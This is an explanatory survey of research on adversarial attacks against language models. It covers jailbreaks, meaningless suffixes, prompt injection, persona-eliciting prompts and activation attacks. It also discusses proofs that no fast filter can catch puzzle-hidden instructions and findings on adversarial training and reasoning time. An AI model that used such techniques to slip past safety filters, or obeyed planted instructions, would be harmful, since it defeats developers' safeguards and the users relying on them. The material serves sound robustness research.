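A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to answer those requests anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

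### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter, but can change text only by adding, removing or replacing tokens, which readers usually notice. No norm separates edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while replacing ten other words may barely affect it.

The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so a language model's input can change without any visible change to the text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested random splits on multilingual maths questions. The random splits lowered the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by about 21%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter version by about 16%. An attacker who searched for the worst split could presumably lower the scores further.

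The right output is often unclear too. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that even human evaluators often disagree on whether an answer breaks a developer's rules, so many of its tests use arithmetic, where the attacker tries to force a particular wrong answer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mostly turns language models into classifiers, such as spam filters, and attacks them by adding a few tokens that leave the correct label unchanged.

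Some of these failures resemble adversarial images, as when a string of tokens that means nothing to people changes the output. Others depend on meaning, as when a user persuades the model, has it play a role or rewords a request. People can fall for those too, so theories about patterns that only networks respond to explain little about them. Prompt injection is in between, because a person would understand the planted instructions but would usually see that they didn't come from their employer.

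### Which premises survive

The linear argument applies only partly to language models. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and many small changes to those numbers can add up just as changes to pixels do. But tokens are isolated points in this space, so an attacker limited to text can't take a small step along the gradient. The attacker can only use the gradient to find promising replacement tokens, and then has to test them. Guarantees based on margins and Lipschitz constants also require a distance between inputs, and standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no finite global Lipschitz constant.

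Natural text is a rough counterpart to the data manifold, since most token sequences are gibberish. A developer could therefore reject improbable inputs. Howe and colleagues built such a filter, but one of their attacks got past it on a random sample, so a filter won't necessarily flag an attack as gibberish.

Superposition must occur in at least one sense. The Pythia models, which researchers often use for experiments, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 512 to 2,560 dimensions in the versions discussed below, so they can't give every token its own perpendicular direction. However, each position in the input holds only one token, so the overlap causes no interference until later layers combine many features. The overlap alone doesn't show that attacks exploit it.

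Researchers have also asked whether transferable suffixes, short strings added to the end of a request, act as meaningful features. Zou and colleagues (2023) described suffixes that work on many requests and transfer between models. One test would be to add the same suffix to many harmless requests. If the answers all changed in a similar way, the suffix would probably carry a pattern the model had learned from ordinary text. If the suffix affected only one model and one request, a flaw specific to that network would be more likely.

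Concentration theorems require an agreed metric, and there isn't one for text. Counting changed tokens is the obvious choice, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's proof for that kind of count assumes that the entries of an input are statistically independent, and the words in a sentence are not.

### Counting dimensions

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested the idea that adversarial examples arise because attackers control far more input dimensions than the output has. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input values and ten classes, so the regions of every class can easily meet near any image. With a language model, an experimenter can vary both the number of input dimensions and the number of output dimensions.

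In Fort's experiments, the attacker changes the activations of the first a tokens, just after the embedding layer, and tries to dictate the next t tokens exactly. If each activation has d numbers of p bits, the attacker controls a·d·p bits. Choosing t tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes t·log₂V bits. If it takes χ input bits to control one output bit, the longest sequence the attacker can dictate is

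t = a·d·p / (χ·log₂V).

For the smallest Pythia model in the table, d is 512 and p is 16, so one attacked token could control about 524 output tokens if χ were 1. Fort measured 24.2 for attacks that succeed half the time, which makes χ about 21.7.

| Model | Parameters | Dimensions d | Output tokens dictated per attacked token | Input bits per output bit, χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
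| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

The length of the dictated sequence grew in proportion to the number of attacked tokens, as the formula predicts. Limiting the attacker to half of the dimensions had the same effect as halving the number of attacked tokens. Fort calls χ surprisingly constant, which is fair for the Pythia family. But three of the models have 2,048 dimensions, and the number of tokens an attacker can dictate differs among them by a factor of three, so training must matter as well.

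Fort then attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing input tokens. Controlling one output token took about eight replaced tokens, so each replaced token controlled about 0.12 output tokens. Attacking the activations of a token controlled about 200 times as many. The difference in the number of bits the attacker can change predicts a factor of about 524. The actual gap was smaller because token attacks needed only 8.3 input bits to control each output bit, while activation attacks needed 21.7. This suggests that much of the protection text gives a model comes from leaving the attacker fewer options.

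The experiments used random text and put no limit on the size of the changes, so they measure how much an attacker can control, not how close an ordinary input is to a failure. Some of the scaling would hold for any system, because an attacker needs at least as many input bits as output bits to force every possible output. A program that copies its input meets this limit exactly without being vulnerable. A classifier with many inputs and few outputs can also be robust, like the linear classifier for black and white squares. The counting argument limits what attacks can achieve but doesn't explain why a model fails within that limit.

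The difference between continuous and discrete inputs still matters in practice. Some models that accept images insert them as activations between the text tokens, which gives an attacker continuous inputs to manipulate. Zaremba and colleagues cite adversarial images that other researchers made for Google's Bard, with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 16/255. These images also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time.

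Zaremba and colleagues also optimised embeddings directly, although ordinary users can't do this. With no limit on length, some embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length, and attacks using a few embeddings almost always succeeded. Capping the length at that of an average real embedding makes the threat model similar to the one for images. Under this cap, attacks that used enough embeddings were still quite effective.

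### Can some prompt bring out any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. Their main theorem has four premises:

1. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
2. The model's distribution over texts is a mixture α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component with weight α > 0 before any prompt.
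3. The two components stay distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already produced, the log-probability of its next sentence is higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on average.
4. P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, with an average score of at most γ, which is below zero.

It follows that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

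The prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. A prompt that reads like the words of a rude character is more probable under the rude component, so the model continues in that voice. Each sentence drawn from P₋ typically multiplies the odds of that component by at least e^β. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the component 10,000 times rarer adds only about two more. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only one or two extra sentences.

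The second premise is easy to satisfy, because a model learns from many sources that behave differently. The third and fourth premises are much stronger. Suppose a model produces a bad sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before. The behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the model has no component of fixed weight that keeps behaving badly sentence after sentence. The theorem therefore covers only behaviours that persist from sentence to sentence, as a persona's would.

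The theorem also assumes that the prompt can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might protect a well-aligned model. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model generates, and it doesn't apply to methods that alter the model's activations while it runs.

They tested the mechanism on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract its components, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used it in place of P₋. After about three sentences of the copy's text, the chat model had moved most of the way towards the same behaviour. A standard aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism for personality traits and attitudes, but it doesn't show that a model would give dangerous instructions as readily.

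The estimate of β was also about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

Their account has little in common with the theories of adversarial images. The prompt isn't a small change, and it works because of what it means. This makes it a plausible explanation of role-play attacks but not of meaningless suffixes. (Wolf and colleagues call the mixture a "superposition" of behaviours, which has nothing to do with overlapping feature directions.)

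### Limits of filters

Developers often add a separate program that rejects harmful prompts or answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that no such filter can be reliable for every model. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even on many processors.

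An innocent prompt can be phrased in many ways, and the choice of phrasing can hide an encrypted message. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers such a message, solves a puzzle to decrypt it and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message. Other versions of the theorem cover every polynomial-time prompt filter, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker using a secret or public key.

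Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It defines harm by the solution to a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve, so the harm is unrecognisable to such filters by design. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

Like the results for cryptographic tasks built for image classifiers, these results show that a hard case exists, but not that ordinary models are hard cases. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behavior is contrived. The assumption that the filter runs faster than the model is realistic, since a filter that needed as much compute as the model would be of limited use. The theorems therefore rule out a fast filter guaranteed to work on every model, but they don't establish how often filters fail on the models people train.

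### Model size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, larger models did not reliably resist attacks better than smaller ones. They tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from the Pythia family and several Qwen2.5 models. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

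Studies of ordinary edits, which involve no attacker, also give mixed results. *FLUKE* (2025) edited maths questions for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Between the smallest model and the largest, its measure of unrobustness fell from 10% to 2% for spelling changes, but only from 22% to 18% for negation. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in maths questions and found no consistent link between model size and robustness across model families.

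Adversarial training worked much more reliably. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas it fell in most experiments with images. Accuracy may have held up because the attacks only added tokens, which the model could learn to ignore without giving up any useful pattern in the original text.

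These figures overstate the protection, which depended on where the string appeared. Larger models trained against strings at the end of the text also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. A model can evidently learn to resist one kind of attack without becoming robust in general.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When both sides doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size they tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued. The closest counterpart to adversarial training on images is training on perturbed embeddings or other internal activations, which finds attacked examples with less computation than searching over tokens. Howe and colleagues didn't test this method, but they suggest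 that it could shift the advantage towards the defender.

### Reasoning time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested two early ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, including arithmetic and reading web pages with planted instructions, attacks generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

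Longer reasoning also made attacks harder for humans, but did not stop them. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were facing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When they reused a successful prompt at another level, it worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

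In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that extra reasoning also helps smaller open models, but consistently makes models less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed. Zaremba and colleagues found that some attacks work by getting the model to reason less.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning is more useful when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, reasoning adds to adversarial training but can't replace it.

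Zaremba and colleagues let an automated attacker reword requests for harmful information, and extra reasoning did little to stop it. The attacker usually removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a question that the model's rules arguably allowed it to answer. The researchers attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between those rules and the program that graded the answers, not to a lack of robustness. A model that resisted every meaningless suffix would still answer such a question, because the difficulty is deciding what it should refuse.
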